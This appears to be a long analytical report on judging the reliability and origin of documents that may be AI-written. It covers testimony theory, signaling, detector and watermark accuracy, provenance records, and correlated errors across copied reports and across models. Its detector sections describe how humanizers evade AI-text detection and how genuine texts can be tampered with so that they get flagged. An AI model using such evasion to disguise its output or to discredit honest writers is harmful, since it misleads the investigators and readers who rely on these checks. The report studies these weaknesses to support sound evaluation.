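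Roth uses the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003, to show that the origin of evidence can determine whether it counts as hearsay. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer testified that she had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labeled tack north of the border. The federal appeals court held that the tack was not hearsay because a program had put it there, but added that a tack placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay".

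Roth argues against treating the programmer as the real witness, because the programmer did not observe the event and often can't predict what the program will report. She compares the programmer to an expert's PhD adviser, who influenced the expert's opinion but is not its source. She also warns that an expert who merely reads out a machine's result gives it a "veneer of scrutiny". The same warning applies to someone who signs and passes on an AI draft without reading it.

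Machines do have one advantage as sources, because people can run them again with different inputs. Roth recommends letting the opposing side do so before trial. She cautions that developers often validate their systems under ideal conditions, while investigators use them for difficult cases. A regulator who tests the drafting tool on 50 files should therefore pick files as messy as the ones she must judge.

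### Why believe what someone tells you

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles anyone to believe a report they haven't checked, and their answers have different consequences for a text whose author is unknown.

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust reports because experience has shown us that they usually match the facts. He thought we would have no confidence in them if people did not generally have good memories, an inclination to tell the truth and a sense of shame when caught lying. On this view, a machine's text can be believed for the same reason as a person's, if similar reports have proved accurate in the past. But the record has to be for the right kind of report. For an unsigned letter, that kind may be as broad as "complaints that reach this office through the web form", which includes reports from both people and machines, so the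 record goes out of date as the mixture changes. A reader also has some reason to trust a stranger, since strangers generally share the traits Hume described, but one drafting tool's good record is much weaker evidence about another tool.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought this demanded too much. He held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that children are the most trusting although they have the least experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's later argument that if a community's reports were mostly false, a newcomer could never work out what its words meant. On these views, a reader may accept a report unless she has a reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists gullibility as a main worry about such views.

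For Reid and Coady, the question is whether an unknown origin is itself a reason for doubt. Their arguments apply poorly to machines. Reid's argument relies on a human tendency to tell the truth. Coady's newcomer learns the language from the reports, but a language model's words already have their meanings from human use, so its output would be understandable even if most of it were false. An unsigned text therefore seems to deserve default trust only to the extent that a person probably wrote it.

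On the assurance view, whose proponents include Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, a speaker who tells a listener something assures her of it as well as giving her a sign that it is true. Nickel explains in a handbook chapter that the listener can gain knowledge because of this assurance. An anonymous letter gives little of it because nobody has to answer for the letter later, and a machine gives none. But a person who signs a machine-drafted text can assure its readers, so on this view readers of a mixed-origin document should care less about who typed the words than about what the signatory undertakes to answer for.

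In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make a similar argument but reach a stronger conclusion. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. They conclude that machines can't assert anything, because they can't bear responsibility, and that their output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it.

Brandom's own example shows why that goes too far. In it, a parrot reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. Brandom denies that the parrot has made a judgment, but he allows an observer to infer from the squawk that something red is there. Similarly, the tool's "tested" entry is weak evidence, with a ratio of 2, even if nobody vouches for it.

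Sparrow and Flenady are more persuasive about what vouching adds. A person who vouches for a claim has to give reasons when challenged, and Sparrow and Flenady count "the machine said so" as an excuse, not a reason. They accept that a person of sound judgment who has watched a tool perform reliably may vouch for it without understanding how it works. They also worry about holding people responsible for output they could not check, and many people who sign AI-assisted reports are in that position.

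Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that we learn from one another's words and not from one another's beliefs, as Rodney summarizes her position on the personal blog *sotto voce*. In her best-known example, a brain injury makes a woman, Bertha, mistake deer for horses and also say "deer" when she thinks she has seen a horse. Her reports are correct even though her beliefs are wrong, so a listener can learn from them. Of the four positions, this one is closest to the likelihood ratio, which also does not depend on what the author believes. For an unsigned text, it means asking how reliable statements like this one are, whoever or whatever produced them.

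Lackey nevertheless reserves the word "testimony" for what persons say. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds the same restriction across the field and traces it to three assumptions about witnesses: that they must intend to inform, that others must be able to hold them to standards, and that it must be possible to trust them. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a system produces with no other human directly involved and that come across much as a person's would. This excludes an AI draft that somebody edits and signs. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis from July 2026, goes further and models AI systems as testifiers, arguing that people already have to choose among them much as they choose among human experts.

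Part of this dispute is about what to call the output, and a regulator can't determine how much to believe from a label alone. For example, Freiman reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", yet thinks a passenger who discovers that no live person is speaking has as good a basis for belief as before.

It is more useful to ask what caused the words than whether a person wrote them. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating an AI system's statements about itself as evidence. One is causation, and the other is reference, roughly whether the words are about the thing they seem to describe. When chatbots deny being conscious, she traces the wording to a small set of example dialogues used late in training. The denial was almost absent from the much larger body of text used earlier. The same question applies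 to a sentence such as "All citations have been verified" in an AI-drafted report. It may be there because the tool verified them, or because such reports usually contain it. A reader could tell which from a log of the searches, but not from the sentence alone.

### Writing effort as a signal

Readers also used to learn something from how much effort a document took to write. The warehouse inspector's letters became weaker evidence once rivals could write false ones with chatbots, and long letters can lose more weight than short ones. A detailed three-page complaint used to be tedious to invent, so its likelihood ratio might have been 10. If chatbots make such inventions five times as common, the ratio falls to 2, even though the honest letters haven't changed.

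In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling, an action is informative when it takes less effort for people who have the quality in question than for those who don't. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what happens when the action takes almost no effort, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Employers there have to choose quickly. They receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

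Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted its job post, on a scale from 0 to 18, and used click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time tended to score higher and were more likely to complete the job. A score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers favored proposals that showed the worker had read the post, while good English and a professional tone had no clear effect.

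After language models spread, the average proposal score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, but employers would pay much less than before for a high score, and a high score no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time to write. An employer who still relied on high scores would have been favoring applicants who had put in less effort.

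To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures don't measure what actually happened after ChatGPT's release. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found a related change in contracts on Upwork, another freelance platform. After ChatGPT's release, clients hiring for the types of work most exposed to AI gave less weight to workers' profile information and more to price.

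The effect may be a different size for complaints and incident reports than for job applications, and this report has no comparable figures for them. The mechanism should be the same wherever readers have treated length and care as signs of good faith. A tired night-shift worker who sends three blunt lines should now lose less by comparison, and a polished ten-page allegation should gain less.

People also give extra credit to testimony against the speaker's own interest because the speaker risks something by giving it. Loi points out that this credit depends on the attribution being genuine. If a rival used a chatbot to fake a manager's admission that his staff skipped a test, the manager risked nothing and the admission deserves no extra credit. Unknown origin therefore most weakens the documents that would otherwise be the most persuasive.

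A complainant can still give a name, agree to an interview or sign a statement that carries a penalty for lying, and each of these remains harder for someone who invented the story. Specific details are also still useful, as long as somebody checks them. A chatbot can write that pallets have blocked the east door since Tuesday as easily as an employee can, but the inspector can check the door.

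## How well origin can be established

When a maintenance entry conflicts with the test rig's log, the regulator has good reason to find out who wrote the entry. She can read it and judge for herself, run it through detection software, check it for an AI system's watermark, or ask for a record of how people and software produced it. Each method is sometimes wrong, so she has to weigh its result as she would any other report.

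### Judging by reading

Most people can't tell machine writing from human writing by reading it, and judges and lawyers seem to be no better. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance. They scored at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text.

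Participants tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, but to dismiss genuine video and text, including documents, as fabricated.

Legal training gave no advantage, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Doing the task lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well they had done. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier conclude that evidence law relies on an ability people don't have, and they propose a change to the court rules.

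Other recent experiments with text mostly had similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants rated how likely it was that a machine had written each news item, and they gave machine and human items almost the same ratings. Knowing the subject doesn't help much. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read human and AI abstracts of the same 15 studies and correctly identified 49% of the AI abstracts and 62% of the human ones.

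Some people who use chatbots heavily do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge English nonfiction articles, half of them machine-written. Four used language models rarely, or never for writing. They were highly confident, but flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones. The other five, who often used language models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

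When a frequent user judged that a machine wrote an article, the likelihood ratio in favor of a machine author was about 23 (93% divided by 4%). For the other four, it was about 1.1, so the same judgment from them was almost worthless as evidence.

The difference from Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's result probably comes mainly from experience with machine prose, which is distinct from legal training. Russell and colleagues also asked their readers to explain each judgment. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, expected people to write more grammatically than machines, and attributed neutral prose to AI. Someone who distrusts formal vocabulary and neutral tone would reject many genuine official documents. Frequent chatbot users knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse.

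*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a similar pattern with images. Analysts who rarely used generative AI wrongly rejected 40.5% of real images, compared with 18.5% for daily users.

Five freelancers are too few to show that every heavy user has this skill. One of them caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none when instructions were used to disguise the articles. The articles were also journalism of up to 1,000 words, which gives a reader far more evidence than a short complaint does. Before an agency relies on its readers, it should test them on its own kind of document, using examples whose authors it knows. Until then, it should give almost no weight to a reader's suspicion or lack of suspicion.

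### What detectors measure and how often they err

Detection software measures how closely the wording of a text resembles machine writing. Some detectors calculate how predictable each word is to a language model, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Others are classifiers, programs that learn the difference from large collections of human and machine text. Both kinds produce a score and flag the text if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer human texts are flagged by mistake, but more machine texts are missed.

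Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what share of human texts it can accept wrongly flagging, then compare how many machine texts each detector catches within that limit. They tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages and matching machine versions. Only Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, stayed within a 0.5% limit without missing many machine texts.

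The research group Epoch AI tested newer detector versions from June 2026 on 495 passages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, flagged none, while a third, Originality.ai, flagged 4%, most of them fiction. Zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. All three detectors caught nearly every machine text written from a simple prompt. They missed 10% to 18% of machine texts when the model had first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style.

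The results are much worse for text that people have polished with AI or disguised. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had a language model either improve each abstract's prose or write a new abstract from the full article. They then ran the output through a commercial "humanizer", which rewrites text to evade detectors.

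| Text | Test | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| Machine text from a simple prompt | Epoch AI | 100% | 99% |
| Machine text imitating an author | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |
| Machine text imitating a scientist | Epoch AI | 75% | 76% |
| Human abstracts from 2013–2015 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after AI polishing | Karr and colleagues | 64% | 38% |
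| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after a humanizer | Karr and colleagues | 1.5% | 4% |

An honest author who asked a chatbot to improve a paragraph was thus much more likely to be flagged than someone who had a machine write everything and then disguised it. The polishing prompt went further than a grammar check, since it asked for better prose and at least some changes. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust to humanizers, but they tested a different humanizer on an earlier version of Pangram. A detector's resistance to one humanizer is weak evidence that it will resist another.

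Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI, so the figure combines false alarms with correct detections.

The origin of government and technical documents can be even harder to establish. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared human text from US federal agencies with AI rewrites. Only one of five detectors rated the AI version as more likely to be AI-written than a human text in more than 80% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 detected only about a third of machine-written mathematical proofs when it worked from text extracted from PDF files.

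### False flags on innocent writers

Paraphrasing can also make human text look like machine text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents. After those documents were paraphrased, a free detector called Binoculars flagged 14% of them. Inserting invisible characters raised its rate to 62%. Someone who wants an agency to ignore a genuine complaint could therefore tamper with a copy so that a detector flags it.

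People writing in a second language face a related risk. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. The main error rates are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them. The share wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability measure, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25% and a classifier called RoBERTa at 93%.

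Park and colleagues then tested the same manuscripts after a professional human editor had corrected the English. Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose to 32%, while the rate for MAGE, another detector, fell from 17% to 8%. The writers and content had not changed, so those detectors were reacting to style. The study had no comparison group of native speakers and did not test the commercial detectors, so an agency that uses Pangram or GPTZero would have to run its own test of their error rates on second-language writing.

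General-purpose chatbots now work as detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and a simple prompt. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000. One author works for Pangram.

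The same models can sometimes name the person who wrote a text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. This depends on how much of the person's writing the model has seen. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named none of the writers of 91 stories by people it had described as unknown to it. A model is therefore unlikely to name someone who has published nothing, but it might well name a specialist who has published many articles. An agency that pastes an anonymous complaint into such a system to check whether AI wrote it may expose the complainant.

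### Why "AI-written" is a poor yes-or-no category

Detectors have to classify every text as human or AI, but their makers and testers disagree about how much AI editing makes a text count as AI. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has been run through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. The same lightly corrected report can therefore be "AI" under one definition and "human" under the other without either detector being wrong.

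Desai and colleagues separate a document's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. Either can come from a person or a machine. The distinction affects how far to trust the valve entry. If an inspector tests the valve, dictates a rough note and has a chatbot write the entry, the entry is about as reliable as the inspector, as long as the chatbot changed none of the facts. If an inspector who never visited the plant rewords the drafting tool's suggestion, the prose is human, but the entry is only as reliable as the tool.

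A detector that measures prose would flag the better entry and pass the worse one. Detecting machine ideas is possible in some kinds of writing. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 98% of the texts in which people had put a model's ideas into their own words, though Gemini 4 Argon recognized only 30%. But the texts were mostly stories, and a plot can reveal its origin. The words "safety valve tested" would be the same whether the idea came from an inspection or from the maintenance schedule.

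Scoring a document in parts doesn't fully solve the problem. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes sentences that changed category when only the text around them changed. In the same trials, Pangram rated a journal article as 93% human although it contained passages openly attributed to ChatGPT. *MixDetect* (2026) presents a method that estimates AI editing word by word, but warns against basing high-stakes decisions about authorship on its estimates alone. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that detectors did worst on machine text that a person had revised by hand.

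An investigator will usually learn more by asking who observed the facts and who checked the wording. A "70% AI" score answers neither question.

### Marks left by the generator

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI system builds into its choice of words, and only someone with the secret key can test for it. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains a simple version, the green list method. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, then nudges the model toward the green ones. A writer without the key will use green words only by chance.

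Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. The probability that at least 140 words of a 200-word text are green by chance is less than one in ten million. A 20-word text with 14 green words has the same proportion, but at least that many would be green by chance about 6% of the time. Short entries therefore contain too few words for the test to rule out chance.

Anthropic uses a different scheme, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to IT Brief Australia, it changes the source of randomness the model uses to choose between similarly suitable words. Anthropic says that Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026 support marking from the start, and that it is adding marking to older models. The mark survives copying and pasting and may survive some editing. The main reason for these changes is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires AI providers to make synthetic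 content detectable.

A detected mark is strong evidence that Claude handled the text but weak evidence that Claude composed it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear even if Claude only proofread or translated a person's writing. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) adds that a person who quotes Claude may carry the mark into their own document. The same mark could therefore appear in a report by an inspector who had Claude tidy her notes and in one by a colleague who had Claude invent an inspection.

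A missing mark is very weak evidence of human origin. Heavy rewriting can remove a mark, and many systems don't mark text at all. According to Axios, OpenAI's watermarking efforts focus mainly on images and audio. Southern (2026) warns in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that text without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Suppose 30% of the machine-written files at the plant carry a detectable mark and none of the inspectors' files do. If the regulator finds no mark, the ratio for a "tested" entry rises only from 3.3 to 3.8.

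A decision maker may not be able to check for a watermark. In November 2026 Stellman wrote that most people still could not test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic makes its detector available to some organizations and plans to widen access.

### Signed metadata and edit histories

A provenance record, such as signed metadata, doesn't rely on clues in the prose. To sign metadata, software attaches a statement to a file, such as which program created it, along with a digital signature that depends on the file's exact contents. Anyone can then check that the statement came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered the file since. Anthropic attaches such metadata, called Content Credentials, to files that Claude produces.

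The signature protects the statement but doesn't make it true. If an inspector enters a false reading, the software will still sign the file. Copying the text into an email or taking a screenshot also loses the metadata. According to the United Nations University, Anthropic's file marking covers image formats such as .png and .jpg. A paragraph typed into a web form would normally have no credentials whoever wrote it, so their absence isn't evidence of human or machine origin.

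Edit histories are more useful for ordinary reports. Saved drafts and version logs can show whether a text grew over two hours or was pasted in all at once. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer, and an honest author may paste in a paragraph she wrote in another program. A history that only the author controls is also weaker evidence than a copy on a server she can't change. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities consider drafts and revision histories together with any disclosed use of AI and the author's explanation of the work.

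The weight of a missing draft history depends on how often authors of each kind would have one. If 90% of inspectors who write their own reports have drafts, compared with 30% of those who let the tool write them, missing drafts favor the tool by 7 to 1 (70% divided by 10%). In an office where nobody saves drafts, missing drafts are not evidence either way. An agency can therefore make missing drafts informative by requiring staff to keep them.

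Logs can also contain more useful evidence than who wrote an entry. If the system recorded that someone typed a valve test entry on a tablet next to the valve, the regulator has evidence that an inspector was there. This supports the claim that the test happened, even if a chatbot later rewrote the entry.

### What a detector result is worth

The regulator can combine a detector's result with the maintenance entry using the same arithmetic as before. Suppose each file includes a page of notes, because three words would be too few for the detector. The detector flags 90% of the tool's files and 1% of the inspectors'. Everything else, including the even odds, is as in the earlier example.

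In 1,000 files, the inspectors wrote 200 true and 20 false "tested" entries, and the tool wrote 200 true and 100 false ones. The detector flags about 2 of the inspectors' 220 entries and 270 of the tool's 300. Of the 272 flagged entries, 182 are right, which is 67%. Of the 248 entries without a flag, 218 are right, which is 88%. In terms of likelihood ratios:

flag: (0.5 × 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.90) = 2.0

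no flag: (0.5 × 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.08 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.10) = 7.3

Before the detector ran, the ratio was 3.3 and the probability that someone had tested the valve was 77%. A flag lowers the ratio but leaves it above 1, so a flagged entry is still weak evidence that someone tested the valve. The calculation assumes that, for each kind of author, the detector is equally accurate on true and false entries.

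The table repeats it under other conditions, changing one thing at a time.

| Situation | Ratio before the detector | Ratio if flagged | Ratio if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fills in half the files | 3.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| The tool fills in only 1 file in 100 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| Half the inspectors polish their notes with AI, and the detector flags 80% of those | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Staff run the tool's files through a humanizer, so the detector flags only 4% | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
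| The tool's false-report rate is 12% instead of 40% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 |

When machine texts are rare, a flag is much weaker evidence of who wrote an entry. If the tool fills in 1 file in 100, about 45% of the flagged "tested" entries come from inspectors, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of inspectors' files. An official who treated every flag as proof of machine writing would wrongly accuse almost one inspector for every correct identification. The lack of a flag adds almost no information, because the regulator already expected that an inspector wrote the entry.

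The humanizer row shows that disguise removes the value of a clean result. The detector misses nearly all the tool's files, so the regulator would be wrong to assume that an inspector wrote an unflagged entry.

Whether the detector is worth running depends on the regulator's threshold for ordering a new test. At 75%, in the first situation, she would order a test if the detector flagged the entry and accept the entry if there was no flag. At 95%, she would order a test either way, so running the detector wouldn't change her decision.

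The detector is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but a flag lowers the probability that the test was done only from 89% to 87%, because the tool is now nearly as reliable as the inspectors. If the tool and the inspectors had identical error rates, the regulator would learn nothing about the valve from even a perfect detector. Before paying for a detector, she should measure how often the tool writes "tested" when nobody has done the test.

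## Several documents that share one hidden origin

Suppose the regulator's file also contains reports on the same valve by two other inspectors, and both entered "tested" too. How much more convincing the three entries are than one, if at all, depends on how the second and third inspectors arrived at theirs, and the reports may not reveal that.

Agreement between documents counts as evidence only if the documents could have disagreed. Suppose two inspectors' reports both say that a valve was tested. If the second inspector looked at the valve's test tag herself, she might have found it blank and left the entry out, so her report adds evidence. If she copied the first inspector's entry, she would have written "tested" whatever the tag showed. For a regulator who has already read the first report, the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the regulator's confidence that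 the valve was tested.

### Relays and shared mistakes

A relay is a document that repeats an earlier report and adds no observation of its own. Suppose a worker notes a near miss, an AI system summarizes the note, a manager quotes the summary in a monthly report and a local newspaper covers the report. These four documents contain only one observation. Some documents are partly relays. If an inspector quotes a colleague's report and adds that she herself saw fresh grease on the valve, only her observation of the grease is new evidence.

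Documents can also share a mistake even though their authors made separate observations. Suppose three inspectors each visit the valve, take their own notes, and give them to the same drafting tool, which changes "test due" to "tested" in all three reports. The regulator should go back to the notes, which are still three separate pieces of evidence. If the reports had instead come from a single observation, she would need to find it and count it once.

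The tool can also write three reports with no observation behind any of them. Its "tested" entry had a ratio of 2. A tool that works from the same maintenance schedule will probably make the same entry every time, so the three together have a ratio close to 2, rather than the 8 that comes from multiplying their separate ratios.

### Three reports on one valve

Suppose that inspectors wrote all three reports themselves. At the earlier rates, each inspector enters "tested" for 80% of tested valves and 8% of untested ones, a ratio of 10. If they worked independently, the regulator can multiply the three ratios to get 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If two of them copied the first report, the combined ratio is still only 10.

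Usually she won't know which happened. Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that two inspectors copied the first. As with a single report by an unknown author, she has to average the probabilities of receiving the reports before she divides:

three "tested" entries if the valve was tested: 0.8 × 0.80³ + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.570

three "tested" entries if it was not: 0.8 × 0.08³ + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.0164

ratio: 0.570 / 0.0164 = 35

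The ratio falls so far because nearly all the false agreement comes from copying, although copying happens in only a fifth of cases. Among 100,000 untested valves, inspectors work independently on 80,000, and all three wrongly enter "tested" for only about 41 of those. On the other 20,000, entries are copied, so one inspector's mistake is enough to make all three false, and this happens for 1,600 valves.

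| Chance that two inspectors copied the first | Ratio for the three reports | Probability of a test, from even odds | Probability of a test, if only 1 valve in 100 gets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 394 | 99.7% | 80% |
| 5% | 117 | 99% | 54% |
| 20% | 35 | 97% | 26% |
| 50% | 16 | 94% | 14% |
| 100% | 10 | 91% | 9% |

Even a 1% chance of copying cuts the ratio by more than half. As with forgery, the loss matters most when the claim is surprising, which is when people most want corroboration.

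Collecting more matching reports can weaken the evidence. With a 20% chance that everyone copied the first report, three matching reports have a likelihood ratio of 35, five have 26 and ten have 15. The ratio falls because independent inspectors sometimes leave the entry out. Ten of them would all enter "tested" for only 11% of tested valves, so ten identical entries are a sign of copying. Disagreement can be reassuring because copied reports would have matched. If two inspectors entered "tested" and the third left it out, the ratio is 22 however likely copying seemed beforehand.

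An intelligence analyst who wants to grade a report as "confirmed by other sources" faces the same difficulty.

### Whether the text reveals a common source

Reading the reports more closely may not reveal whether one source copied another. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), Bara proves this for a simple case. Two reports agree, and each source is right 70% of the time. If the sources worked independently, the probability that they are right is about 85%. If one copied the other, it is 70%. The text is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the text can give the right probability in both.

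Bara then had a small language model read short, invented memos about a company's revenue and estimate the total. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because the range had become far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, it did so 93% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

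The 32 estimates shared the memo's own inaccuracy, and they also shared the model's habits of misreading. Across repeated readings of the same memo, the model's errors had a correlation of about 0.72, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A formula from survey statistics converts correlated reports into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of reports and r is the correlation between their total errors. Bara's estimates give an r of about 0.81, so the 32 reports were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even if the model had misread the memo in unrelated ways each time, the reports would have been worth only about 2.8, because rereading a document can correct reading errors but not errors in the document itself.

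Software that groups similar texts is often used to remove duplicates, but it was a poor guide to common sources in Bara's test. The number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when the style of the explanations accompanying the estimates changed, but by only 0.04 when the true number of memos went from one to four. Bara used a single small model and deliberately artificial rewording, so real documents may be easier to sort. Still, a regulator shouldn't treat three reports as independent just because they are worded differently.

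### An experiment with recorded lineage

A provenance record that lists which reports drew on which would remove most of this uncertainty, provided the reader uses it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI models use such a record. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a valve is open. The prompt gave a starting probability, each source's past record of right and wrong measurements, and a list of reports. For each report, it specified whether the author had made a new measurement or only read an earlier report, and it identified that earlier report. A simple program could calculate the exact probability from the prompt alone.

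The researchers used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and no human participants. They trained one version of each model only on the correct probabilities for cases without relays. They trained a second version on the same cases and also taught it to keep its answer when a relay arrived and to adjust it by the right amount when a new measurement arrived.

After eight relays, which should have changed nothing, the first version's answers had moved by an average of 1.0 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) for Qwen and 1.1 for Phi, or a factor of about three in the odds. A model that started at 80% could have drifted to about 92% without any new evidence. The average includes drift in both directions, so some answers may have moved down instead. For the versions with the extra training, the odds changed by only about 10%.

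Huang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in which the same author reported the same result, once as a copy and once as a new measurement. Before the extra training, the models' responses to the two differed by only about 3% (Qwen) and 7% (Phi) of the correct amount. Afterward, the figures were 78% and 77%. The models had the lineage in their prompts both before and after the training, so recording it was not enough by itself. The retrained models responded to new measurements about as accurately as before, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore new reports.

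In a simulation, each model's confidence then determined how many imaginary people repeated its answer back to it. After three rounds, the extra training had reduced the drift by 71% for Qwen and 91% for Phi.

Huang and colleagues state several limits. They assumed the lineage was always correct, and they have yet to test missing or false lineage, larger models, realistic documents or human readers. They measured each model's preference between the words YES and NO, not a probability that the model wrote out. The retrained models also gave slightly worse probabilities when the starting odds and track records differed from those in training. The two versions were trained on different kinds of examples, and the first version's examples included no relays, which probably explains part of the gap.

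An agency that uses an AI system to weigh reports can run a similar test by adding a document that openly repeats one already in the file and checking whether the system's answer changes.

### Different models, same mistakes

If an agency has several AI models check a report, the models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them.

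Later tests have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a reader without the answer key would not know which one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first follows from the second or contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the formula above gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. People often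 disagree on this task, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models to judge true and false claims. They read some of the judgments from the models' internal activity instead of their answers. By one such method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

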